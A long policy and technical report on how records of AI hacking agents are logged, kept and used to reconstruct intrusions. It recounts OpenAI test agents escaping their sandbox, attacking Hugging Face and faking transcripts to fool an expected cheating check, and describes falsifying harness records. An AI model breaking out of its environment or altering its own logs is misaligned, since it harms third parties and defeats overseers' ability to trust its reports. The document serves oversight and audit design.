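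The prototype has two features that would help an overseer. First, it encrypts each entry with a separate key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. The time and the tool's name stay unencrypted, and a hacking unit would have to change that. Second, the entries have fixed fields, which make them easier to search. When the team looked for one safety check, a text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the proper field returned only the correct entry.

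Other recent systems deal with narrower problems. *aiAuthZ* (2026) keeps its chain on a different machine from the agent and can erase the encrypted contents of an old entry without breaking the chain. A unit could use this to delete a bystander's messages and still prove that an entry had existed. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) deals with crashes, which destroy any entry held only in a machine's memory. Its system measures whether a decision survives a crash once the recorder has acknowledged it. A harness could wait for that acknowledgement before sending each command. The system has no outside witness service, so the agency would have to add one.

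### Trusted hardware

Special hardware can reduce the need to trust an administrator. *Right to History* describes attested append-only memory, a small protected component that can add entries but can't change them. It added about 4 percent overhead to the distributed system that used it.

A protected processor could also run the gateway that records the agent's commands. The processor would issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running, and an inspector could compare this with the version the inspectorate had approved. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work and warn that someone might steal the key that signs the attestations. The agency would also have the hardware in its own building, so even if it could not alter the processor's memory, it could unplug the machine or connect an agent without going through the gateway.

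The table sets the methods against the five parties.

| Method | Whom it stops | Who can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Log on a separate machine | The agent, and an operator without access | An administrator, the agency, or an intruder who reaches the machine |
| Hash chain or Merkle tree alone | Anyone who edits an entry but can't replace the hashes | An administrator, the agency, or an intruder with the same access |
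| Forward integrity | An intruder, for entries written before the break-in | Anyone who has kept an old key, including the agency |
| Signature on the latest hash | An operator or intruder without the private key | Whoever controls the key, usually an administrator or the agency |
| Checkpoint with an outside witness | All five, for entries the checkpoint covers | Anyone who rewrites the log before the checkpoint, or has the witness's help |
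| Attested hardware | An operator or administrator | The agency, by going around the hardware |

### Checkpoints from a secret agency

Only the outside checkpoint can detect changes made by the agency itself, but it is also the method most likely to worry a secret service. A root reveals nothing about what an agent did, but the timing of roots can reveal when agents were active. If a unit published a root after every 100 entries, ten minutes of work at two requests per second would produce 12 roots. A foreign service watching the publication site could see which nights were busy and might match them to break-ins on its own networks.

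Bindschaedler and colleagues' design would have this problem, because their blockchain contract stores the sender's address, the batch number and the time with each root, and anyone can read them.

A fixed schedule would hide the tempo. The agency could publish one value at midnight every day, whether or not it had done anything, and cover all its units with the same value. The value must look new even when the log hasn't grown, and it must not reveal the number of entries. One way to achieve both is to publish

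Cₜ = H(Rₜ ‖ nₜ ‖ sₜ)

where Rₜ is the day's root, nₜ is the number of entries, and sₜ is a fresh secret random number. Outsiders would see 32 bytes of apparent noise. Later, the agency would give an inspector Rₜ, nₜ and sₜ, and the inspector would check that they produced the published value. The agency could not substitute a shorter log, because that would give a different Cₜ.

With one checkpoint a day, an agency would have until midnight to rewrite that day's log. It would probably be better for the logging machine to send roots every minute over a classified network to a witness with security clearance, such as an inspector general, and for the agency to publish only the daily value. The minute-by-minute roots would limit what an administrator could rewrite, and the public value would stop the agency and the witness from jointly changing the record months later. The machine should send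 roots even when no agent is running, so that the traffic doesn't reveal when agents are active and the witness knows to investigate if a root is missing.

A self-deleting agent could easily send home a 32-byte root, but the root would be nearly useless without the log.

### Missing and false entries

All of these methods protect what the recorder wrote. They can't reveal an action that the recorder left out, and they protect a false entry just as well as a true one.

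Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* with two imagined versions of the same period. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sends a third without approval, but leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both versions, including its hashes, signatures and checkpoints. A reviewer who has only that log can't tell which version happened, so they can't soundly conclude that every email had approval.

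*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same weakness by adding a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding tool, and then making aider falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

They also found omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects them and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model. In a hacking log, the missing calls could include an attempt to enter a machine the order did not cover.

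A badly designed setting can create a much longer gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic uses automatic filters to block conversations that might help someone make a biological weapon. On the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models, a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the recording of conversations that the filters would have flagged.

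The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. In that time, about 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's report, gives the same figures and also attributes the failure to an "internal use" flag.

The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could use another model to search them. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety tests, and 62 from other sources. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

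A hash chain on the filters' log would have passed verification throughout those eleven months because nobody had altered an entry. Anthropic could investigate only because it had a second record that the setting did not control.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the failure, recommends that no single setting control both blocking and logging. It also suggests regularly sending known violations through the system to check that it catches them. A hacking unit could adapt this by having an agent try a forbidden login on one of the unit's own test servers every day. If the refusal did not appear in the log, the unit would know within a day that its logging had failed.

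### A second recorder

A test like that can reveal a broken recorder but not a single missing entry. To find a missing entry, a reviewer needs an independent record to compare with the log. Dai and colleagues built one, which they call a ledger. Software outside the harness recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with every process started and file changed on the machine where the agent worked. The researchers then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Anything only in the ledger was an omission by the harness, and anything only in the harness's record was a likely fabrication or rewrite.

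The comparison caught all 28 of aider's false records. In a stricter test, with the rules fixed before any of the runs, it detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The stored ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked. But when Dai and colleagues gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add false entries, 35 got past the check by repeating a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. The team then changed one line of the rules, and the revised check caught all 50 attempts in the next round.

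The company that supplies the model may hold another copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's records of 708 model calls and found that they matched the ledger exactly. Such a copy would be valuable to an overseer because the agency can't alter it. But the provider would have no copy if the agency ran the model on its own classified servers.

A hacking unit also can't easily record every process on a stranger's server, as Dai and colleagues did on their own machines. It would have to place the second recorder inside its own network, and a team that does not run operations should control it. In the Order 17 example, the agent reached server B through server A, so a recorder at the edge of the unit's network might capture only encrypted traffic to server A, which the order allowed. To capture the login to the clinic's server, the recorder would have to sit between the harness and the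 point where the unit encrypts its commands.

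## How long records are kept and who holds them

Hashes and outside checkpoints can show that part of a log is missing, but they can't restore it. The entries for Order 17 may no longer exist when a reviewer asks for them, depending on how long the unit had to keep them and who else has a copy. US records law generally sets a minimum retention period, and privacy law sometimes sets a maximum for the same files.

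### When a trace is a federal record

The Federal Records Act requires US agencies to document their essential transactions. Information is a federal record under the Act if an agency made or received it in the course of public business and kept it, or should have kept it, as evidence of its activities or for its informational value. The agency decides whether information meets this definition. It may destroy a record only under a schedule, which is a list of record types and retention periods approved by the National Archives.

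On 21 August 2026, the National Archives applied this definition to AI in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. The guidance is mainly for staff who use chatbots to research, summarise or draft, and it does not discuss agents that break into computers. Under it, an audit trail does not become a record merely because an agency keeps it inside an AI system, but it does if, for example, the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation.

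If that example were applied literally to state hacking, a unit could delete a trace before anyone had a reason to investigate, then argue that no record had ever existed. But the National Archives also tells agencies to consider whether they used the material in official business, controlled it, or need it to meet legal obligations. Agency policies must "make possible a proper scrutiny by the Congress". Under those tests, a hacking agent's trace is most likely a record as soon as the harness saves it.

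The guidance also describes two kinds of short-lived record. A "transitory" record is one that an agency needs for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation. The agency may destroy it when it has no further use for it. An agency may destroy an "intermediary" record once it has created the later record that the first one fed into. General Records Schedule 5.2, which covers such records, excludes anything needed as evidence of decision-making. That should stop a unit from treating a trace as an intermediary step towards its final report, but the guidance omits the exclusion from its short definition.

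An intelligence report written by an AI agent falls under the same retention schedule as one written by a person. A harness that the agency wrote is also a record, but an unmodified commercial model is not.

### Which schedule covers a hacking log

The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 3.2* (2023) covers information security records across the government. It lets agencies destroy full packet captures (complete copies of network traffic) after 72 hours and cybersecurity event logs after 30 months, or keep either longer if needed. If a US unit had carried out Order 17 and followed the 72-hour period, it could have erased its recording of the clinic's traffic on 7 March, three days before the order expired.

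However, this schedule does not fit hacking well. It covers the protection of an agency's own systems and excludes "system data or content". Its items on access logs also exclude monitoring for mission activities such as law enforcement. A trace of an agent entering someone else's server is a record of the mission, so it belongs under a schedule for the agency's operations.

The federal regulations in eCFR's *Implementing Disposition* (2009) bar one department from using another's records schedule. US Cyber Command is a combatant command under the statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations*, and the Joint Staff issues a schedule for such commands. Army Cyber Command, which is buying ECHOTRIBBLE, would normally follow the Army's schedule. Parts of the log from a joint operation could therefore fall under different schedules.

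The National Archives' *Protecting Permanent Records* explains that if no schedule covers a record, the agency must treat it as permanent until the archivists approve one. An agency must therefore keep all traces of a new kind until a schedule covers them. But a newly approved schedule normally applies to existing records too, so the agency could later get permission to destroy the traces it has kept.

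The CIA's "operational files" label exempts certain files from searches under the Freedom of Information Act, but it does not authorise anyone to destroy them.

The National Archives' *Request for Disposition Authority* (2026), approved on 15 July, is a public schedule for the records of a military cyber unit, the Coast Guard's three Cyber Protection Teams. With the owners' consent, the teams search for weaknesses and intruders on the networks of ports and other maritime organisations. Each mission's final report is kept permanently. The teams must destroy the raw data that contributed to their analysis within seven years of the end of the calendar year, and other raw data within one year. There is no minimum retention period for either kind of raw data, and the teams must destroy it earlier if they have met their obligations to the network's owner.

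That is reasonable when the owner has consented and receives the report. If a covert unit followed the same pattern, its overseers would keep the unit's account permanently but be unable to check it. The request's number dates from 2022, which suggests approval took about four years.

### The end of the 2021 logging memorandum

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set the main federal retention periods for security logs in its 2021 memorandum M-21-31, which required agencies to keep most logs searchable for 12 months and in storage for another 18. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) rescinded that memorandum on 22 May 2026. Vought, the office's director, wrote that keeping vast quantities of data "without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

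Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, but the new memorandum is not entirely consistent about the six-month requirement. In its table of progress levels, only the highest level requires six months of searchable logs. Under the timetable, agencies have to reach only the level below, which requires three months.

Neither memorandum governs national security systems, and the new one also exempts certain other systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Most military and intelligence hacking units therefore have to get their retention periods from other sources. The memoranda might cover a federal police unit working on ordinary government systems.

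Such a unit should not assume that it can now delete its event logs after a year. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 3.2, Information Systems Security Records* (2024) says that only an approved schedule can authorise destruction, and Vought's memorandum leaves existing schedules in place. In June the National Archives' *GRS Status Updates* (2026) listed the 72-hour and 30-month items as still under revision, and a revision typically takes nine months to a year or more. The 30-month item defines its logs as those that M-21-31 requires, but M-21-31 no longer requires any. The safest course is to keep the logs for the full 30 months until the archivists issue a replacement.

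### Which logs expire before a review begins

Keeping a log for a year would be enough for most of Congress's regular briefings. A year could easily be too short for a lawsuit or a criminal case, especially after a covert operation, because the people affected may not learn of it for years.

| Review or claim | When it can begin | What may already be gone |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly briefing to Congress | Within a few months | Packet captures kept for 72 hours |
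| Annual inspection on the Dutch model | Often the following year | Transitory records, and raw data under a schedule like the Coast Guard's |
| Damages claim under the Federal Tort Claims Act | Up to two years after the claim arises | Logs kept only for the one-year minimum |
| Most federal prosecutions | Up to five years after the offence | Event logs destroyed after 30 months |
| Claim over certain unlawful interceptions | Up to two years after the victim could reasonably have discovered them | Possibly everything except permanent records |

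The Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise abroad, so it would matter mostly when an agent damaged something in the United States, such as the water utility in Anderson's example. Congress may be the slowest reviewer of a military operation overseas. The Senate Intelligence Committee began its study of CIA interrogations in 2009, about seven years after the interrogations started.

Even an internal failure can last longer than a short retention period. A faulty setting at Anthropic stopped its filters' records for eleven months. If the company had kept raw transcripts for only six months, it could not have searched conversations from the first five months when it discovered the fault.

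### Legal holds

A legal hold suspends the normal destruction of records that may be needed in a court case, including one the agency can reasonably expect. The agency's lawyers tell everyone who holds relevant material to keep it, and administrators have to turn off any automatic deletion.

Under federal regulations (eCFR), an agency may keep records past their scheduled destruction date if a court orders it or if the agency needs them for less than another year. Longer extensions usually require written approval from the National Archives, which calls records kept past their destruction date "frozen". The National Archives can also withdraw permission to destroy a whole type of record across the government.

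A legal hold is placed only if somebody expects a case. The dental clinic in the Order 17 example doesn't know that an agent copied its mail, so it won't threaten to sue. The unit's own log may be the only warning that a case is possible. A well-designed harness would place a hold automatically when an agent entered a machine outside its order, which would have protected the Order 17 log starting at 02:10:44.

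The hold must also cover the approval screens, the second recorder's files and the keys that decrypt them. An encrypted log is useless if a routine process erases its key.

Contractors have their own reasons to keep records. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. This was an accident, not a state operation. In a client note about the incident, *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), the law firm Alston & Bird advised companies to preserve records of their agents' permissions, prompts, tool use and approvals. These records could show what a company had intended and whether it could have foreseen an intrusion.

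The same logs could help the other side. But the firm also points out that courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A contractor that set its logs to delete after a week might have trouble convincing a court that it did so only to save space.

### Duties to delete

The 4,112 messages from the clinic probably include patient details that the unit had no authority to collect. Keeping the messages for years so that an inspector can check the operation would prolong the intrusion into those patients' privacy.

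Section 309 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2015, one of the minimisation rules for US intelligence agencies, generally limits retention to five years. It applies to collection without a court order that is likely to pick up Americans' private communications. Agencies may keep a message longer if, for example, it contains foreign intelligence or everyone in the exchange appears to be a foreigner. They may also keep messages for "technical assurance or compliance purposes", which could preserve evidence for a review, provided they report access to those messages to the congressional intelligence committees.

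A duty to destroy records can override an ordinary hold. If a statute requires an agency to destroy a record after a set period, federal regulations forbid the agency to keep it longer without a court order. Courts can also order an agency to destroy a temporary record before its scheduled date.

European data protection law is stricter about police files. The Law Enforcement Directive requires time limits for erasing personal data or for regularly reviewing the need to keep them. Germany's Code of Criminal Procedure handles the conflict between privacy and review well. Police must immediately delete recordings that intrude on the core of a person's private life, but must document that they obtained and deleted them. If police keep other data only so that a court can review the operation, they may not use the data for anything else.

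Privileged material, such as messages between a suspect and a lawyer, needs similar care. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, an agency that wants to keep a privileged item must tell the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who can order its destruction. In US criminal cases, prosecutors often give such files to a separate "filter team" so that investigators don't read them.

AI agents make deletion harder because they copy text into several parts of the trace. When an agent reads a message to decide what to do next, the text appears in the tool's result, in the model's next input, and perhaps in the agent's notes or in instructions to a sub-agent. Erasing the mail archive would leave these copies behind. Data can also survive in backups, and inspectors found that the Dutch police still had one that should have been deleted.

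### Keeping proof without the content

A harness can avoid much of this by storing collected content separately from the log. The log entry for 02:19:33 would keep all its fields, including the number of messages, and add a hash of each message. The messages would go into an encrypted store with its own deletion date. After they were deleted, a reviewer could still see that the agent had copied 4,112 messages from a server outside the order.

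Hashing each message separately is more useful than hashing the whole archive, because the clinic's mail changes every day and a later copy of the archive would have a different hash. Old messages would still match their hashes if the clinic had kept them exactly as they were. At 32 bytes each, the 4,112 hashes take up only about 132 KB.

As with the log entries, the unit should add a secret random number to each message before hashing it. If it keeps those numbers, it can still link the hashes to patients, and European law may treat the hashes as personal data. It could keep the numbers until the deadline for claims has passed and then erase them. The count and the route would remain, but nobody could match a message to its hash.

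Descriptive fields can also reveal too much. A file name containing "biopsy results" and a patient's name discloses medical information even to someone who can't open the file. The log could replace the file name with a number and keep the original in the encrypted store.

A hash does not show whether a message was privileged or related to the suspect. Before the unit deletes disputed content, someone outside the operating team should read enough of it to record what kind of material it is and why it must be deleted. A later reviewer would have to rely on that person's judgement.

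### Whether storage is too expensive

Suppose a government runs 1,000 agents, each agent takes 5,000 actions a day, and each action needs 20 KB in the log:

1,000 × 5,000 × 20 KB = 100 GB a day

That is 36.5 terabytes (TB) a year, not much more than the 30 TB of raw data that the Coast Guard's three teams collect. Thirty months of logs would come to about 91 TB. At an assumed $25 per terabyte a month, storing them would cost roughly $2,300 a month. Even if secure storage and extra copies made that ten times as expensive, the cost would be small for an organisation that could run 1,000 hacking agents.

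The estimate depends on what the harness saves. A model's input usually repeats much of the earlier conversation, so storing the whole input at every step might take 200 KB an action, or 1 TB a day. Storing each message once and referring back to it avoids most of that storage. At the ratio Dai and colleagues measured, a second recorder would raise the total from 100 to 378 GB a day. The files that agents copy from their targets could be much larger than the log, but they are also the files privacy law is most likely to require the agency to delete.

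Storage cost is therefore a weak reason to destroy action logs early. Vought complained about logs from whole government networks, much of which nobody used. The time needed to read the records is a more serious limit. The 1,000 agents would produce five million entries a day, and a person reading one per second without a break would need 58 days to get through one day's entries.

### Who holds the trace

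An agency that runs its own harness can keep the trace on its own machines. If a contractor runs the harness, the contractor may have the only full copy, much as the Dutch police's data was stored for a time on their supplier's servers. A model provider usually has less, because it sees what passes between the harness and the model but may not see a command that the harness blocked or a result that never went back to the model.

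The provider may also delete its copy quickly. Under its standard terms in 2025, OpenAI kept what business customers sent and received through its API for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. An agency can't rely on the provider's copy for an inspection a year later.

Records law may not fill this gap. According to the National Archives, an agency has not necessarily "received" material that sits only on a provider's platform unless it downloads or otherwise captures the material and uses it for official purposes. A provider could therefore delete the trace under its normal terms without destroying anything the agency regarded as a federal record.

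A court can sometimes stop the deletion. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, and the obligation lasted until September. The order did not affect business customers who already had no-retention agreements.

In a classified deployment, the provider may see nothing. In 2024, for example, Microsoft made a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 available to US intelligence agencies on a network cut off from the internet. An inspector general with the right clearance could hold the outside copy of the logs instead.

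Federal regulations require contracts for agency functions to specify that the government owns the necessary records and will receive them. A hacking contract should also list the records the supplier must deliver, including tool calls, model versions and any access by the supplier's maintenance staff. It should require delivery within hours rather than months, cover subcontractors, and forbid the supplier from deleting records until the agency confirms that its copy is complete.

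The contract should also let overseers request the records directly, because a unit under investigation should not control what its overseers see. Federal inspectors general can already subpoena a contractor's documents, but a subpoena can't recover a trace that the contractor has lawfully deleted.

### The danger of keeping a full log

Hacking units have a strong security argument against keeping logs for long. A complete log shows which flaws an agency exploits, how its agents move between machines, and which foreign systems they have entered. Anyone who stole it could warn the targets, repair the flaws, reuse the methods, or give the log to another AI agent as worked examples.

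In 2016, a CIA employee, Joshua Schulte, stole a large collection of the agency's hacking tools and documents, which WikiLeaks began publishing in March 2017. An internal CIA report later that year found that users had indefinite access to historical data, which supports the case for limiting what a working system keeps. It also found that the agency didn't notice the theft until WikiLeaks announced it, because its monitoring and audit logs were poor. The CIA could estimate only that it had lost between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and the larger figure is equal to almost a year of logs from the 1,000 agents.

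Deleting logs would not have protected the tools, which a unit has to keep if it wants to use them again. A better response is to move old logs off the working system, encrypt each operation's logs separately, and require two people from different organisations to unlock each set. The operating team could keep a brief index. These measures would limit what one thief could take, although the overseer's key would also become a target for foreign services.

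Keeping a method secret also tends to matter less as owners repair flaws and replace equipment, while a damages claim or a prosecution may still be years away. This is a reason to restrict access to a log rather than destroy it. Some details, such as a human source's identity, may remain dangerous to reveal for decades. The unit could replace those details with a code and store the key elsewhere.

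In 2005, Jose Rodriguez, who ran the CIA's clandestine service, ordered staff to destroy 92 videotapes of interrogations recorded in 2002. He later said he did so because a leak would have endangered the officers who appeared in them. A special prosecutor investigated the destruction and brought no charges over it. The agency's inspector general had reviewed the tapes in 2003, and the written cables about the interrogations survived. When Senate staff began their study in 2009, they could read those cables but could no longer compare them with the tapes.

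## Rebuilding an intrusion from its records

When only the intruder's log survives, reviewers are in the same position as the Senate staff were without the tapes. A reconstruction is most reliable where records kept by different people describe the same event, so much of the work is finding and matching those records.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to reconstruct intrusions from records. Each had discovered that AI agents in its cybersecurity tests had attacked real systems. The intrusions were accidental and no state had ordered them, but they are the fullest public evidence of how well investigators can reconstruct what a hacking agent did.

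### From raw logs to a sequence of events

Investigators first copy the records, before anyone repairs a machine or deletes a file. They start with whatever will disappear soonest, such as the contents of a computer's memory or a temporary sandbox. They hash each copy, note who made it and when, and leave the original alone.

Stopping an intruder can destroy evidence, because the quickest way to clean a machine is to erase it. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over an internal server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's August technical report, staff took the server offline and built a new one, but kept the old one's storage. Having that storage is probably why OpenAI could later date the first file agents had written there to 20 April.

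The next step is to align the clocks. Suppose the dental clinic in the Order 17 example gives an inspector the log of server B. The police unit's log shows a refused login at 02:10:31 and a successful one 13 seconds later. Server B's log shows the same two attempts, also 13 seconds apart, but starting at 02:06:19. The server's clock was therefore 4 minutes and 12 seconds behind the police unit's, and the inspector can add that amount to the times of the server's other entries.

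| Server B's log | Corrected time | Unit's log | What the inspector can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:06:19, refused "admin" | 02:10:31 | Refused login | Both records agree |
| 02:06:32, accepted "backup" | 02:10:44 | Accepted login | Both records agree |
| 02:12:05, "backup" opened the invoices folder | 02:16:17 | No entry | Unexplained |
| 02:15:21, "backup" read the mail archive | 02:19:33 | Copied 4,112 messages | Both agree on the act, but only the unit recorded the number |

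If the server's clock also ran slightly fast or slow, the difference would change during the night. The inspector would then need matching events from the beginning and end of the operation to correct for it.

The entry for the invoices folder is the most important one in the table. Agent 3 may have opened the folder with a command that the harness failed to record, or the clinic's backup software may have opened it, if it uses the same account and was running at the time. The inspector should mark the entry as unexplained, then ask the clinic when its backups run and which address the session came from.

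A single command can produce dozens of entries on the target, so investigators also group entries that belong to one step. Grouping makes a long log easier to read, but it can hide an odd entry among ordinary ones. If the inspector had filed everything between 02:10 and 02:20 under "copied the mail", nobody would have asked about the invoices. Each group should therefore keep links to its raw entries. Matching the two logs before grouping their entries is also safer.

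The report should state a confidence level for each finding. An event that appears in two logs with different owners deserves more confidence than one that appears only in the intruder's log. Findings are weakest when investigators infer them because later events would make little sense without them.

### What Hugging Face could rebuild

OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through flaws in the package server, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face noticed first, when its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several signals and flagged a break-in.

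Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company's staff ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to build a timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. The company had worked out that an autonomous system of AI agents was behind the attack, but still did not know which model they used.

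On 27 July the company published a longer technical timeline. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

Hugging Face recovered these actions from the agents' own logs, some of which it retrieved while fighting off the intrusion. The logs were in a sandbox that the agents had taken over and used as their base. A customer of another company had left it open to the internet. Hugging Face then matched the commands in the logs with records from its own dataset-processing machines and its API. The agents had encrypted many of their commands and split them into pieces, but an AI model helped Hugging Face decipher most of them.

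The total of 17,600 counts only the actions that Hugging Face recovered. The company had only some of the logs, so the agents must have taken more. The total also includes work that the agents did before they got into Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts: 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. According to OpenAI's table of events, the agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. More than a quarter of the recovered actions therefore came before then.

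HiddenLayer, a security company, also had records, because it had found two public repositories where the agents left files for later collection. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* reports that the company catalogued 547 objects and retrieved 510 of them, including the source code of the agents' tools, the output of their commands and stolen files. An investigator could use these copies to check whether a command in the agents' log produced the output recorded there. They are especially useful because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face controlled them.

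### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

OpenAI had received warnings before the break-in. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected scanning on the company's research network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A second alert on 5 July led staff to discover that agents had administrator control of the server. Staff repaired the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

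When Hugging Face announced its intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI did not connect the two. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

On 19 July another alert reported unusual account activity on the package server, and OpenAI at first saw no link between this alert and Hugging Face either. Staff then examined files that the agents had left in an outside storage account. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in the files and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, in which it had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

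The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because the agents had used some that people had accidentally published on the internet, where another intruder could have found them too. The server's name could have meant that OpenAI was a second victim. The storage account was stronger evidence, because OpenAI knew its agents had been using it and Hugging Face had found it while investigating the attack.

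OpenAI identified its agents about nine days after they obtained the first secrets. The two companies made the connection by comparing details each already had.

### What METR and Redwood could check

OpenAI also let outsiders examine its records. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and reasoning of one agent. From these, the researchers estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

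OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which its staff had chosen by searching for known steps of the intrusion. Such a search tends to confirm what investigators already know, because it may miss transcripts in which an agent did something unexpected. After the researchers pointed out that their data were incomplete, OpenAI searched instead for every transcript that mentioned the board's location and found 1,196.

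To test whether that was enough, the researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. An overseer could test a hacking unit's records the same way, by picking events at random from one record and looking for them in another.

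The transcripts had gaps, partly because the agents' sandboxes sometimes reset and wiped recent history. The researchers believed they still had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board. They had no times for individual actions, only approximate times for the start and end of each transcript. They estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

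A more serious problem was that some transcripts contained false entries. The agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they looked for ways to fake the transcripts. Some broke out of their sandboxes and replaced part of the software that carried out their commands. An agent could then appear to run one command while running another. In one trial, an agent entered a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST".

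METR found clear signs of such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. All were small experiments, and the agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts. The researchers could not rule out subtler cases they had missed.

The OpenAI report, by contrast, states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate records of tool calls had affected the logs that OpenAI's graders or monitors see. The two reports may be describing different things. Neither found that an agent had successfully changed a stored entry, but the agents had falsified some results before the log recorded them. The distinction hardly matters to a reviewer, because the entry is wrong either way. A hash chain would not have revealed the false entries, but a second recorder might have.

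The researchers had similar doubts about the message board. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights that would probably have let them edit or delete messages. The researchers thought it unlikely that the agents had done so to any important extent, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove non-public information from the published text. The researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Their remit did not include the extent of the break-in or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

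### Where the three accounts differ

OpenAI's report and the METR analysis give matching times for the main steps. An agent found exposed Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July. Early on 11 July, a malicious dataset made a Hugging Face server disclose secrets, and that afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's machines. Hugging Face's count of actions also peaks on 11 July.

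This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because METR's data came from OpenAI and OpenAI drew on METR's work for its own report. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. The best independent evidence is Hugging Face's own platform logs and the files HiddenLayer collected.

The accounts differ most over the number of attackers. Hugging Face's timeline attributes the whole campaign to "the agent", while METR counted about 700 agents. Both descriptions make sense given what the investigators could see. The agents shared tools, credentials and a base, so they could look like a single attacker from the target's side. Someone reviewing a state operation with only the target's logs might attribute the work of hundreds of runs to one.

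OpenAI's own logs could have caused the same confusion. By design, many test runs had used the same login for the package server, so the researchers had to trace messages back to individual transcripts to find out which agent had written them.

The investigators also disagree about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test, and OpenAI likewise describes them as looking for solutions. METR concluded, mostly from the agents' written reasoning, that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

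The extent of the damage is harder to verify. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared connected to the tests. The two accounts are compatible because the code belonged to Hugging Face, not its customers. But both come from the companies with the most at stake, and METR did not check them.

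METR does not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time in the middle of the attack, around the start of 12 July. Someone may have ended the runs, or the runs may have reached a limit. A good reconstruction should leave such a gap visible, as METR's does, instead of filling it with the more likely explanation.

### AI models as investigators

Both investigations depended on AI models to read the logs, and safety filters interfered with both. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked its requests for containing real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. METR's team had trouble with OpenAI's filters too, until OpenAI gave it access without them.

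An inspector general investigating a hacking agent would face the same problem, made harder because the logs are secret. The inspector would need a suitable model on a classified network, tested before the first case.

How far to trust the model depends on the task. When a model decrypts a command, an investigator can check the result fairly easily, because a wrong answer will usually be gibberish. A summary of what an agent did over many hours is much harder to check.

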